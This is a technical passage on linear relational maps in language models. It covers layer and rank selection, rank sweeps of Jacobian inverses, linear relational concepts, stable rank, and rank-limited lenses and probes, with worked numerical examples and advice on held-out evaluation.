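Causality drops at an earlier layer than faithfulness. The edit described in the previous section changes only the hidden state at the subject's last token after the chosen layer. Attention heads in earlier layers have already read the original states at that position and may have copied information from them to later tokens, which Hernandez and colleagues call leakage. If "Messi" is edited after layer 15, the tokens of "plays the sport of" may already contain information about football, and the remaining layers combine it with the edited state.

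The linear map is probably not the cause, because inserting the target subject's own state, which involves no approximation, stops working at about the same layers.

Leakage affects which layer a search selects. The team chose the layer and the rank of the pseudo-inverse together to maximize causality, and no relation had a subject layer later than 11. For the sport relation, the choice was layer 6, just before the range in which the map works well. The GPT-J faithfulness scores in the previous section come from these layers, so some are probably lower than another layer would give. The OLMo-3-7B scores next to them come from settings chosen for faithfulness, which may explain part of the difference between the two models. When the team chose settings for faithfulness instead, the correlation between faithfulness and causality across relations fell from 0.84 to 0.74.

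The published settings also show that later layers tend to go with higher ranks. Grouping the 46 relations by subject layer and averaging the ranks gives:

| Subject layer chosen | Relations | Average rank chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Raw embedding to layer 4 | 14 | 91 |
| Layers 5 to 7 | 19 | 114 |
| Layers 8 to 11 | 13 | 166 |

This doesn't show that a later layer raises the rank, because the groups contain different relations. The last group includes fathers, with hundreds of answers, and superheroes' real names, with a hundred. Capital city and largest city are a closer comparison, since they share the same 24 countries and many of the same answers. The search chose layer 3 and rank 68 for capitals, and layer 10 and rank 74 for largest cities, with a causality of 0.99 for both. The ranks were almost the same even though the layers were seven apart. Many layers may also work about equally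 well for countries, with small differences in the scores determining which one the search chose.

### Moving the object layer

Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, changed the object layer as well. They inverted the map to get one direction in the subject's hidden states for each possible answer. They measured accuracy as the share of subjects for which the correct answer's direction had the largest dot product with the subject's state. They counted an edit as a success if it made the new answer more probable than the old one, which is easier than making it the most probable answer overall.

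Their main version stops several layers before the end and averages over all the object's tokens. The comparison version uses the final layer and only the object's first token, as Hernandez and colleagues do.

| Model | Subject layer | Object layer | Object tokens | Accuracy | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 17 | 21 | All | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Llama2-7b | 17 | Final | First only | 0.74 | 0.78 |
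| GPT-J | 14 | 20 | All | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| GPT-J | 14 | Final | First only | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The two versions differ in both the layer and the tokens, so the gain of seven points in Llama2-7b could come from either. In the same study, about 98% of the test answers for GPT-J have only one token, so the average and the first token are the same vector. The gain of three points in GPT-J should therefore come mostly from the layer, although it is small compared with the variation between random splits (a standard deviation of about 0.02 for each score). In Llama2-7b, where 28% of the answers have several tokens, Chanin and colleagues tested every object layer from 18 to the last. Earlier object layers improved accuracy for one-token answers, and more so for longer ones.

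This may be because the last layers prepare one specific token. "Bill Gates" and "Bill Clinton" start with the same token, so a state that only has to produce "Bill" doesn't need to distinguish the two people. Earlier layers may still represent the person.

A map that ends at layer 21 doesn't directly predict the next token, because the decoder head takes final-layer states as input, so another score has to replace faithfulness. The matrix also covers only the four layers between 17 and 21. Its rank doesn't reflect anything that attention heads carry from the subject after layer 21, and it isn't comparable with the rank of a map that runs to the end of the model.

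The same study varied the subject layer from 10 to 21 in Llama2-7b, with the object layer fixed at 22. Accuracy rose until layer 19, but causality was highest at the earlier layers. GPT-J showed the same trade-off. Chanin and colleagues applied their edit at every layer so no attention head could use an unedited state at the subject's last token. The trade-off remained, so leakage from that token can't fully explain it. They suspect the limitation comes from using a single pair of layers, and suggest combining directions from several.

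### Surface and abstract properties

The best layer also depends on the kind of information. Valer and colleagues trained their probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. In Llama, the probe agreed well with the model's answers about language and tense from the early layers on. For subjectivity and truth, agreement rose to a peak in the middle layers. Gemma followed the same pattern except on subjectivity, where its answers hardly vary.

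Measuring all four properties at a single early layer would have made tense look linear and truth much less so, although both are nearly linear in Llama's middle layers. Any difference in rank at that early layer would partly reflect how early each property becomes readable.

The best choice of layer also depends on the score. In Llama's last layers, the divergence between the probe's probabilities and the model's often rises, while agreement on the first choice barely falls. A wide range of layers therefore looks equally good if only first choices are measured, but the middle layers look better when probabilities are compared. In Gemma, the divergence rises in the last layers on every data set.

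Results from early layers can also depend on wording. For the truth data, the team tried three pairs of answers: True and False, Valid and Invalid, and Yes and No. Gemma's results differed considerably between the pairs in the early layers and less in the middle ones. The choice of words made no difference at any layer in Llama.

### The best of 36 settings

These results support choosing the layers separately for each relation. But trying many settings and reporting the best score makes a relation look more linear than it is, because the best score is partly due to luck.

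Take a relation with 20 test subjects and a map whose true faithfulness is 0.5 at every setting. A single setting has about a 6% chance of getting 14 or more subjects right. If a researcher tries six layers and six values of the scale factor β, and the 36 results are independent, the chance that at least one setting gets 14 or more right is about 88%. The expected best score is 14.7 out of 20, or 0.73. A normal approximation gives almost the same value:

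0.5 + 2.12 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.74.

The square root is the standard deviation of a single score, about 0.11. The factor 2.12 is the average distance, in standard deviations, from the mean to the largest of 36 independent normal draws. A relation that the map gets right half the time would therefore have a reported score of almost three-quarters.

The real settings are correlated, because all 36 use the same 20 subjects, and neighbouring layers or similar values of β give nearly the same predictions. Similar settings therefore usually get the same subjects wrong. If every pair of scores has a correlation of r, the normal approximation multiplies the excess by √(1 − r). With r = 0.9, the expected best score falls from 0.74 to about 0.57. If all the settings made identical predictions, choosing among them would not raise the expected score. Some settings are also much worse than others,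 which leaves fewer that could score best by luck.

The bias shrinks as the number of subjects grows. With 1,000 subjects instead of 20, the calculation for independent settings gives 0.53. The bias therefore distorts comparisons between relations, because Rohweder and colleagues report in-sample scores for relations that differ greatly in size. Choosing the best of 36 settings inflates the scores for relations about countries and first names more than for those about parents and landmarks.

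Chance can also change the apparent rank. Suppose faithfulness truly levels off at 0.80 from rank 20 upwards, but one cell at rank 150 happens to score 0.90. If a researcher picks the lowest rank that reaches 95% of the best score, the threshold is now 0.855. The cells at rank 20 fall short of it, so the relation seems to need many more dimensions than it does.

### A procedure for choosing

The following steps avoid most of these problems:

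1. Divide the subjects into three groups before computing anything. Use one group to estimate W and b, another to choose the settings, and the last to measure the final score.
2. Test every combination of subject layer and rank, including the full rank. If β or the object layer also varies, include it in the same grid.
3. Choose the best combination on the second group of subjects, with the measure that the study is about. A layer chosen for causality may be a poor one for faithfulness.
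4. Score that combination once on the third group.
5. Report the scores for the whole grid along with the chosen cell, and give the number of subjects.

A joint grid over layer and rank can find a layer where the full matrix is noisy but a truncated one works well. Choosing the layer at full rank and then sweeping the rank at that layer is simpler, but it can miss such a layer. The joint grid need not take much more computation. One backward pass gives the derivatives of one output number with respect to the subject's state after every layer, so a program can collect the Jacobians for all subject layers in the same 4,096 passes. It can then compute every truncation at a layer from one singular value decomposition.

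Valer and colleagues used a joint grid of this kind for their Jacobian maps, with five layers, ten values of β and five ranks, and chose the settings using 10% of the data. The middle layer worked best in seven of eight cases. In three of the four cases for Llama, the best rank was 100, the largest they tried, so a higher rank may have worked better.

Relations with few examples are harder to divide. If 24 countries are split into eight for fitting the map, eight for choosing the settings and eight for the final score, one country changes that score by 12.5 percentage points. Repeating the whole procedure over many random divisions and averaging the final scores makes better use of the data, provided that the settings are chosen separately for each division. Another option is to choose the layer in advance, using other relations with the same kind of subject.

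*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) scores its maps on held-out examples but warns that a repeated default token can still inflate faithfulness. A useful check is to compare the map's score with the score from always giving the most common answer.

The full grid lets readers judge how much the chosen cell depends on luck. If layers 7 to 17 all give similar scores at rank 50, the choice among them hardly matters. If layer 12 scores 0.75 and its neighbours score 0.50, the peak could easily be noise, and the rank measured there needs to be tested on new subjects.

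## Sweeping the rank of the fitted map

After choosing the layers, a researcher has one matrix W for each relation, which in GPT-J has 4,096 singular values. A rank sweep tests how many of them matter:

1. Decompose W into its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, each with an input direction v_i and an output direction u_i.
2. Choose a rank r, keep the r largest singular values and set the rest to zero.
3. Test the result on subjects that played no part in estimating W.
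4. Repeat for many values of r, from zero up to the full rank.

Step 3 can be a forward test or an inverse test. A forward test puts the truncated matrix W_r into the linear map and measures faithfulness. An inverse test uses the pseudo-inverse W_r† to compute an edit of the subject's hidden state and measures causality. If Δo is the intended change in the output state, the two calculations are

W_r s = σ₁ (v₁ · s) u₁ + … + σ_r (v_r · s) u_r,

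W_r† Δo = (u₁ · Δo / σ₁) v₁ + … + (u_r · Δo / σ_r) v_r.

The forward calculation multiplies by the singular values, and the inverse calculation divides by them. Each increase in rank adds a singular value no larger than those already included, so the increase tends to change the forward result only slightly but can change the edit a lot.

In the examples on Ecosyste.ms' *linear-relational* page, Chanin's software library uses one function to truncate a map and another to invert it, and each takes its own rank. Training a map at a fixed low rank is a different experiment from both, because training can adjust the remaining directions to account for the missing ones.

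The two tests also start from different baselines. At rank zero there is no edit, so causality is zero. The forward map at rank zero is just the bias b, which gives the same answer for every subject and is correct whenever the model gives that answer too. Hernandez and colleagues in effect measured this case in GPT-J when they set the scale factor β to zero, which also removes W from the map. Faithfulness averaged 17% over all relations, compared with 59% at the β they chose, so the singular values of W account for 42 of the 59 percentage points.

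### A forward plateau and an inverse peak

Suppose a matrix has singular values 10, 5 and 0.01, and every vector is written in terms of the matrix's input and output singular directions. Suppose also that the edit should change the output by (10, 5, 0.1). The 0.1 is noise, because the output states for Miles Davis and Cat Stevens also differ in ways unrelated to instruments.

| Rank | Forward: output for the input (1, 1, 1) | Inverse: edit for the target (10, 5, 0.1) | Noise as a share of the edit's squared length |
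|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0% |
| 2 | (10, 5, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 0% |
| 3 | (10, 5, 0.01) | (1, 1, 10) | 98% |

At rank 1, both calculations lack a component that matters, and rank 2 restores it. At rank 3, the forward output barely changes, but the edit is seven times as long as at rank 2, and noise makes up 100 of its squared length of 102. In a sweep, the forward score would level off at rank 2, while the inverse score would probably peak there and then fall.

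If the model were exactly linear and W were exactly right, the edit at rank 3 would change the output by (10, 5, 0.1), as intended, so the algebra alone doesn't explain the fall. The extra 10 units do harm because a real model is only roughly linear, and only near the hidden states of actual subjects. Layer normalisation also scales the edited state back to a standard size, which shrinks the two useful components along with the noise. Errors in W add to the problem.

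### The sweep in GPT-J

Hernandez and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-J. Faithfulness and causality both rose with rank up to about 256, or 6% of the 4,096 dimensions. Above that rank, causality fell and faithfulness stayed level. The researchers concluded that ranks below the peak leave out important singular values and ranks above it include noisy ones.

The plateau in faithfulness means that the remaining 3,840 directions add little to the predictions. They may still contain information about the subjects, since a direction that raises the probability of "trumpet" from 60% to 70% has no effect on faithfulness.

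The figure of 256 is also approximate. Hernandez and colleagues write it as 2⁸, and if they doubled the rank at each step, the best value could lie anywhere between 128 and 512. The ranks they selected for individual relations average about 122, based on the groups in the previous section, but they chose those ranks together with the subject layer in a different experiment. The difference may also matter little if causality changes little between ranks 122 and 256.

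### Linear relational concepts

Chanin and colleagues call each direction from the inverted map a linear relational concept (LRC), and use these directions as a classifier. For example, a hidden state for "Paris" should point more towards the direction for "located in country: France" than the one for "located in country: China".

The method has three steps:

1. Average the Jacobians and biases from 20 prompts, spread as evenly as possible over the relation's answers. Each prompt starts with four other examples of the relation, and the model has to answer it correctly.
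2. Invert the average Jacobian W at rank 192.
3. For each answer, apply the inverse to the output state o of every training prompt with that answer, take the average, and scale it to length one.

The formula for the direction before scaling is

v = average of W†(o − b).

The scaling makes the factor β unnecessary, since β would change only the length of v.

To edit a subject, they subtract the direction for the old answer and add the one for the new answer:

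Δs = β′ × |s| × (v_new − v_old).

Here |s| is the length of the hidden state, and β′ is a separate scale factor, set to 0.05 for GPT-J and 0.075 for Llama2-7b. When the probabilities of the old and new answers are compared, an answer with several tokens is given the probability of its least probable token.

#### Data and comparison methods

The team took its data from the 47 relations of Hernandez and colleagues. It dropped relations such as capital cities, where each answer has only one subject, because no second subject would be left for testing. This left 10,671 pairs in 39 relations, of which 21 are factual, seven commonsense, seven bias and four linguistic. The team trained on half the pairs and tested on the other half, with at least one training example for every answer. It repeated this with five random splits, and the test prompts contained no examples.

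Only answers shared by two or more subjects can appear in the test half, which excludes most of the answers to relations such as "person father". Jacobian maps do worst on these relations, so the accuracy below isn't comparable with the faithfulness scores for GPT-J.

Chanin and colleagues compared their directions with two alternatives. One is the direction that a linear support vector machine (SVM) learns to best separate subjects with one answer from the rest. The other is the average hidden state of the training subjects with that answer.

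| Method | Accuracy, Llama2-7b | Causality, Llama2-7b | Accuracy, GPT-J | Causality, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear relational concepts | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Support vector machine | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Average hidden state | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

These scores give every relation the same weight. The team also compared LRCs with the SVM by pooling all test subjects, so that large relations count for more. In Llama2-7b, this reduces the LRCs' accuracy advantage from eight points to between two and four, though it remains statistically significant in all five splits. In GPT-J, the advantage almost disappears. Averaged over the splits, pooled accuracy is 0.803 for LRCs and 0.798 for the SVM. LRCs were significantly better in one split and the SVM in another.

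The accuracy advantage therefore comes mainly from relations with few pairs. On these relations, the SVM is limited in the same way as the regression on eight pairs, because each training example gives it only one hidden state.

The advantage in causality is more consistent. With pooled subjects, it is between 10 and 17 points and significant in every split of both models. The gap between classifying and editing is widest for the average hidden state, which has an accuracy of 0.73 and a causality of 0.56 in GPT-J.

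Chanin and colleagues point out that a correct answer doesn't prove that the hidden state contains the fact. GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person called Eastwood. The data still includes such pairs, and the team expects higher scores without them.

#### The rank sweep in Llama2-7b

Inverting the map at low rank improved both scores much more than using the full inverse. Both scores peaked near rank 200, which discards more than 95% of the 4,096 dimensions. Chanin and colleagues credit this truncation for the method's ability to generalise, and suggest that the largest singular values hold the important parts of the relation.

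Both scores depend on the inverse, because even the classifier uses directions computed with W†. The experiment therefore shows that 200 directions give the best inverse. Unlike the GPT-J test, in which faithfulness levelled off, it did not test forward predictions, which may need a different number of directions.

#### Fitting the map to one example

Chanin and colleagues also fitted a map to a single example. In Llama2-7b, a French city was a much worse example than a non-French one for finding the direction for France, although one would expect it to be the best choice.

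| Example used to fit the map | Accuracy | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Has the same answer as the concept | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Has a different answer from the same relation | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The team doesn't know why, but suspects that an example with a different answer has a regularising effect, keeping the direction from fitting one case too closely.

The formula for v suggests a more specific reason. A map fitted to one example, with subject state s₀ and output state o₀, has the bias b = o₀ − W s₀. Many answers in the data have only one training example. If that same example also supplies the output state for the concept, then

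W†(o₀ − b) = W†W s₀,

and o₀ has cancelled out. At rank r, W†W keeps the part of s₀ that lies along the r largest input directions and removes the rest. If the example is Lyon, the direction for France is thus a filtered version of Lyon's own hidden state, including whatever else those directions hold about Lyon. If the example is Shanghai instead, with states s₁ and o₁, the result is

W†(o₀ − b) = W†W s₁ + W†(o₀ − o₁).

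The second term is the inverted change from China to France, which is the contrast the classifier needs. This is consistent with the gap in accuracy, but no experiment has tested the explanation. It less clearly explains the gap in causality, because subtracting one filtered subject from another might still produce a useful edit.

### Noise in the inverse peak

The rank at which an inverse works best depends partly on how accurate W is, how clean the target change is, and how the researcher inverts the matrix. The peak in Llama2-7b therefore doesn't by itself show that a relation occupies about 200 dimensions.

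Averaging Jacobians can produce a small singular value along a direction that strongly affects the output for each subject, because the effects cancel. Suppose that moving one unit along some input direction changes the output for Miles Davis by 1 and the output for Cat Stevens by −0.98. The average is 0.01. In a forward test, an error in such a small entry hardly matters. In the inverse, a noisy target of 0.1 along this direction leads to an edit of 10 units. The average map predicts that this edit will change the output by 0.1, but Davis's own Jacobian predicts a change of 10.

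The number of examples can therefore move the peak. If the errors in individual Jacobians are independent, averaging four times as many Jacobians halves the error in W. Suppose the i-th true singular value is 100/i, and only singular values larger than the error are usable in the inverse. Halving the error from 1 to 0.5 then doubles the best rank from about 100 to about 200, although the model is the same. This matters for the Llama2-7b result because Chanin and colleagues used only five examples per map in their sweeps, compared with 20 in their main experiment.

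More examples improve the estimate of W but don't remove the noise in the target, because the output states for Davis and Stevens differ in more than the instrument. Averaging the output states of many guitarists would cancel much of what is specific to Stevens.

The results of a sweep also depend on how the map is inverted. Hernandez and colleagues mention that the inverse could use every singular value above a fixed threshold instead of a fixed number of them. A smoother option, common in statistics, replaces 1/σ with σ/(σ² + λ), where λ is a small positive number. With λ = 1, the edit in the worked example becomes about (0.99, 0.96, 0.001), which is almost the same as the edit at rank 2 even though it uses all three singular values. A sweep with this inverse might have no peak, so the need to discard directions comes partly from dividing by σ and not from the relation itself.

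The result also depends partly on structure in the model. If the useful part of the target change were spread evenly over all 4,096 output directions, cutting the rank to 200 would remove most of it and the edits would fail. The edits succeed with the truncated inverse, so a few hundred directions are enough to change the answer. The peak doesn't show that the remaining directions are irrelevant, since they may contain real information that the estimate is too noisy to recover.

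A researcher can separate the two explanations by repeating the sweep with more examples and with averaged targets. If the peak moves to a higher rank, noise was setting the limit. A researcher can also fit W twice, on two sets of examples with no subjects in common. Directions that appear in both matrices are unlikely to come from the choice of examples.

### Four ways to state the rank

The peak of an inverse sweep shows which rank to use for editing with a given W. Forward sweeps in GPT-J have no such peak, so the natural summary is the saturation point, the lowest rank that scores close to the full matrix. Small errors in W affect the saturation point less than the peak, but the saturation point depends on what counts as close. The capital city relation has only 16 test subjects in GPT-J, so a single country can determine whether a rank reaches 95% of the full score, unless the researcher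 averages over many draws of examples.

The saturation point also depends on β, which scales W s relative to b. A larger β can let a truncated map overcome the bias at a lower rank. Researchers should therefore keep β fixed within a sweep, or choose it again at every rank and say so.

The other two measures need no test subjects. One is the number of directions needed to reach some share of the squared singular values, such as 90%. The share has a simple meaning: if the kept directions account for 99% of the sum of squares, the matrix they leave out has 10% of the full matrix's overall size, because 0.1² = 0.01. The other is the stable rank, which compares the sum of squares with the largest square:

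stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁².

*MSign* (2026), a paper on preventing instability in language model training, describes it as a measure of how spread out the singular values are. It is near 1 if the largest singular value dominates, and near the ordinary rank if they are all about equal. It needs no cutoff, and multiplying the matrix by β doesn't change it.

These measures can give very different numbers for the same matrix. The table compares the matrix from the worked example with a larger one that has one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1.

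| Measure | Singular values 10, 5, 0.01 | One singular value of 10, a hundred of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rank | 3 | 101 |
| Directions for 90% of the sum of squares | 2 | 81 |
| Directions for 99% of the sum of squares | 2 | 99 |
| Stable rank | 1.25 | 2 |

A matrix with a stable rank of 2 may need more than two directions to predict the answer. In the larger matrix, the dominant direction might raise the scores of all instruments equally, while the choice between "trumpet" and "guitar" depends on some of the hundred weaker directions. Only a forward test would reveal this. The share of squares has the same weakness as stable rank.

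### Stable rank in exact linear maps

The lowest published values come from *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, which freezes a model's nonlinear terms to get a map that is exact for one input. Each token in the text has its own matrix, which maps the token's raw embedding to the predicted output state. Over 100 short phrases, the average stable rank for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. Llama's first token is a marker that opens every text, while Qwen's is part of the phrase, so the two figures are for different kinds of token. For later tokens, the stable rank was higher in Qwen than in Llama.

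The paper concludes that language models work in extremely low-dimensional subspaces. This is weaker evidence about relations than it seems, because a rank-one matrix can always reproduce one output from one input. The matrix y xᵀ / (x · x) turns x into y for any two vectors, whatever the model computes in between. The frozen map isn't built this way and could have a high rank, but its exact match on one input doesn't show how many directions are needed to tell a hundred musicians apart.

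These maps also have no bias vector. In the map W s + b, the bias supplies much of the output that all subjects share, such as the fact that an instrument comes next. Without a bias, the matrix has to produce this shared part, which may take one large singular value. The words the paper reports for the leading output directions fit this explanation. After "To see", the leading direction in both models favours common continuations like "the", "a" and "what". For 21 of the 100 phrases, the two models' leading directions gave very similar sets of common next words.

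Stable rank also depends on how many layers a map spans. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, measured stable rank across the 28 layers of Llama 3.2 3B for the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". The stable rank of the map from the embedding to a given layer fell steadily with depth, while that of the maps for individual layers had a large peak near the end of the model.

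The two results are compatible because multiplying matrices can increase the dominance of one direction. For example, a layer that stretches one direction by 2 and another by 1 has a stable rank of 1.25. Two such layers in a row stretch the same directions by 4 and 1, so their product has a stable rank of about 1.06. A map from an early layer to the end of GPT-J may therefore have a lower stable rank than Chanin and colleagues' map across four layers of Llama2-7b, even if both models represent the relation in the same number of dimensions.

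## Limiting rank in training and in the model's weights

A rank sweep starts from a finished matrix and discards its weaker directions. Researchers can also fix the rank first and then fit the best map of that rank. To do this, they write the map as a product of two thin matrices,

W = B A,

where A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and r columns. A reduces the subject's hidden state to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into the output state. Training can change every entry of A and B, but the rank of W can never exceed r.

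A more drastic approach is to cut the rank of the model's own weight matrices and see how its answers change.

### Truncating against training

Truncation gives the rank-r matrix closest to W when all possible inputs count equally, whereas training minimizes error only on the hidden states in the data. Suppose W multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 1, and every subject has the hidden state (5, 1) or (5, −1). The correct outputs are (50, 1) and (50, −1). Truncation to rank one keeps only the larger singular value and gives (50, 0) for both. A map trained at rank one can be exact, because its bias can supply the constant (50, 0) and its matrix then only has to reproduce the second coordinate.

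Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, measured this difference in GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. They trained lenses, which are maps from an intermediate hidden state h to a state from which the model's own decoder head can predict the next token. Their map is not specific to any relation. One lens per layer has to work for every token of ordinary text, whether or not the text states a fact. It has the form

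(I + B A) h + b,

so the limit on rank applies only to the deviation from the identity, which is the W − I of the first section. The training target is the model's own final probabilities, and the error is the KL divergence from them. The table gives the error on new text.

| Rank of the deviation | Error at the final layer | Average error over 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.076 | 1.037 |
| 4 | 0.057 | 0.878 |
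| 8 | 0.055 | 0.799 |
| 64 | 0.043 | 0.600 |
| 384 | 0.036 | 0.539 |
| Unrestricted | 0.041 | 0.543 |

Truncating the deviation of the unrestricted lens to rank 64 raised the error at the final layer by 54%, to about 0.063. The lens trained at rank 64 stayed within 7% of the unrestricted one, and even the lens trained at rank 4 did better than the truncated lens.

The unrestricted deviation is not close to low rank. Its 64 largest singular values account for only 59% of the sum of squared singular values. Pettyjohn and colleagues conclude that training at low rank finds a different solution of similar quality. Two very different matrices can produce nearly the same predictions, because they only have to give similar results for hidden states that occur, and only in ways that affect the decoder head's output.

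The 7% difference is no larger than the variation between training runs, since three runs of the unrestricted lens had final-layer errors between 0.039 and 0.049. The truncated lens's error is clearly outside that range. Averaged over all layers, however, the lens trained at rank 64 is about 10% worse than the unrestricted one. Its first token also matches the unrestricted lens's only 70% of the time on average. Part of this disagreement comes from training a second lens at all, because agreement is only 79% even at rank 384.

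A truncation sweep on a relation's map therefore gives an upper limit on the rank the relation needs. If a Jacobian truncated to rank 200 predicts as well as the full one, then 200 directions are enough, but a different matrix of rank 20 might do as well. Finding such a matrix requires data. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained on about 260 million tokens, while the capital city relation has 24 countries. With so few examples, a map trained at low rank can fit the training subjects and fail on others.

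### Rank-limited probes

The same method can measure how many dimensions a probe needs. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, applied it to grammar in two older models, ELMo and BERT. They trained a matrix that reduced each hidden state to r numbers, together with a small nonlinear classifier that took those numbers as input. They repeated this for every r from 1 to 32 and then for 64, 128 and so on. They report the smallest r whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the best.

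The control used the same kinds of labels, assigned arbitrarily. The results below are for layer 8 of BERT, where each hidden state has 768 numbers.

| Task | Accuracy | Dimensions | Accuracy, arbitrary labels | Dimensions, arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech of a word (45 labels) | 0.88 | 7 | 0.75 | 256 |
| Grammatical relation between two words (45 labels) | 0.90 | 5 | 0.25 | 64 |
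| Which word another word depends on | 0.81 | 13 | 0.71 | 12 |

Seven dimensions are enough to distinguish 45 parts of speech, but predicting arbitrary labels for the same words takes far more dimensions and is still less accurate. The last task is an exception, and Hernandez and Andreas suspect that its control is too easy because it has only three different labels. When they kept individual numbers of the hidden state instead of weighted sums, they needed more than half of the numbers, so the few directions that encode part of speech are spread over much of the vector.

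Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, used rank-limited probes on facts to compare transformers (Pythia and Falcon) with state-space models (Mamba and FalconMamba), which carry information along the text in a fixed-size state instead of using attention. The facts came from the LAMA T-REx data set, which pairs Wikidata triples from 41 relations with Wikipedia sentences. For each relation, they trained a linear probe W = B A to pick the object from all the answers in the data. They used up to 10,000 examples per relation and trained on four-fifths of them.

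At any given rank, the probes were about equally accurate in the transformers and the state-space models, at every layer. This is surprising because a single principal direction accounts for a disproportionate share of the variance in the transformers' hidden states, while the variance is spread much more evenly in the state-space models.

The probes, however, read the hidden state at the last token of the object. In a sentence that calls *The Simpsons* an American sitcom, the probe has to identify the genre from the state at "sitcom", when the model has already read the answer. The probe thus measures how many dimensions it takes to identify a word in the text, which may be fewer than it takes to get from a subject to an object that the model has not yet seen. The ranks are therefore not comparable with those of the Jacobian maps for GPT-J.

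#### Variance and facts

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also tested whether the directions of greatest variance carry the facts. For each relation, they computed the principal directions of the hidden states, then trained the probe with the largest few removed, and again with only those few kept. Removing the dominant direction lowered accuracy by similar amounts in transformers and state-space models, whereas it should have hurt transformers more if that direction held an unusual share of their facts. They conclude that the dominant directions reflect broad properties of a transformer's hidden states and are not the main carriers of facts.

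A direction in a hidden state can have little variance and still carry useful information. Suppose that one coordinate is ±100 depending on the word's position in the sentence, and another is ±1 depending on the continent. The first coordinate has 99.99% of the variance but no information about the continent. A linear probe can still read the continent from the second coordinate by giving it a larger weight, but keeping only the direction with the most variance would discard that information.

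Removing the dominant directions lowered accuracy in both architectures, so the removal test doesn't show that these directions lack useful information. As the paper acknowledges, the probes also don't show that either kind of model uses them to produce text.

In a further experiment on general text, an autoencoder, a small network trained to reproduce its input, compressed each hidden state to r numbers and expanded it again. The researchers put the result back into the model for a single token and measured how much the output probabilities changed. Across layers, these errors in Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B had a correlation of 0.86 at r = 64 and 0.91 at r = 512. A stricter measure that also penalises differences in the size of the errors gave 0.64 and 0.83. These figures exclude Mamba's last layer, which was far more sensitive to compression. So the two models lose information in a similar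 pattern, but the amounts differ noticeably at low rank.

### Limits set by examples and answers

A fitted map can have a low rank because of how the researcher fitted it. One limit comes from the number of examples. Put the hidden states of n subjects side by side as the columns of a matrix S, and the output states as the columns of O. If n is less than 4,096, many matrices satisfy W S = O. The usual choice is the one with the smallest sum of squared entries, called the minimum-norm solution. If no subject's state is a weighted sum of the others, it is

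W = O (SᵀS)⁻¹ Sᵀ.

O has only n columns, so W has rank at most n. W maps every direction perpendicular to all n subjects to zero, regardless of what the model does with that direction. Fitting a bias usually means first subtracting the average column from each of S and O. The columns of each matrix then sum to zero, which lowers the limit to n − 1. The centred columns of S are no longer independent, so the formula needs a pseudo-inverse, but the limit still holds. A regression with a bias therefore has rank at most 7 on eight examples and at most 23 on all 24 countries.

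Ridge regression, which adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to SᵀS, has the same limit. With gradient descent, the rank of W depends on the starting point. Each step adds multiples of n rank-one matrices, one for each example. If W starts at zero, its rank can't exceed n. If it starts with random entries, it will probably have full rank at the end, but most of that rank comes from those random entries. This limit doesn't apply to an average Jacobian.

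The choice of target can lower the rank further. If a researcher trains a map to produce the decoder head's vector for the correct answer, O has only about five different columns for "landmark on continent". After centring, the minimum-norm map therefore has rank at most four in every language model.

#### The number of answers

A probe for m answers needs at most m − 1 dimensions (see the section on estimating the map). *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) describes the effect of using fewer. A probe with m − 1 dimensions can rank the answers in any order, but some orders become impossible with fewer dimensions. For example, a probe for four answers in two dimensions can produce only 12 of the 24 possible orders.

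The performance of a rank-limited probe for five continents must level off by rank four, because a higher limit no longer restricts the probe. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz average over many relations, and performance on those with few possible answers levels off early in every model. This may partly explain the match between transformers and state-space models.

The limit of m − 1 is only an upper one, and the number of dimensions that a probe really needs can be far smaller. Place m answers at equal distances around a circle and give answer y the weight vector

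w_y = (cos(360° × y/m), sin(360° × y/m)).

Suppose m answers are evenly spaced around a unit circle, and the probe maps a subject's hidden state to a point at distance λ from the centre, in the direction of the correct answer. The correct answer scores λ and its two neighbours score λ cos(360°/m), so the correct answer scores highest however many answers there are, although the margin shrinks. With 100 answers, the neighbours score 0.998λ. Two dimensions can in principle separate a hundred instruments or a thousand people by highest score, so high accuracy at a low rank does not measure how many answers a model stores.

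With 100 answers in this arrangement, turning the point by more than 1.8 degrees changes the answer. The probabilities are also harder to match. Giving the correct answer a probability of 90% requires a λ of about 1,460, whereas about 6.7 would be enough if the 100 weight vectors were equally far apart in 99 dimensions. A study that compares probabilities will therefore tend to find a higher rank than one that scores only the first choice.

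The position of the weight vectors also matters. Without a bias, an answer whose weight vector lies at the centre of the circle always scores zero. Some answer on the circle always scores more, so the central one can never come first. More generally, an answer can never come first if the other answers' weight vectors enclose its own. Grivas and colleagues checked the output layers of 150 models for this and found tokens that could never come first in 13 of them. All 13 were translation models, and most of the tokens were rare or noisy.

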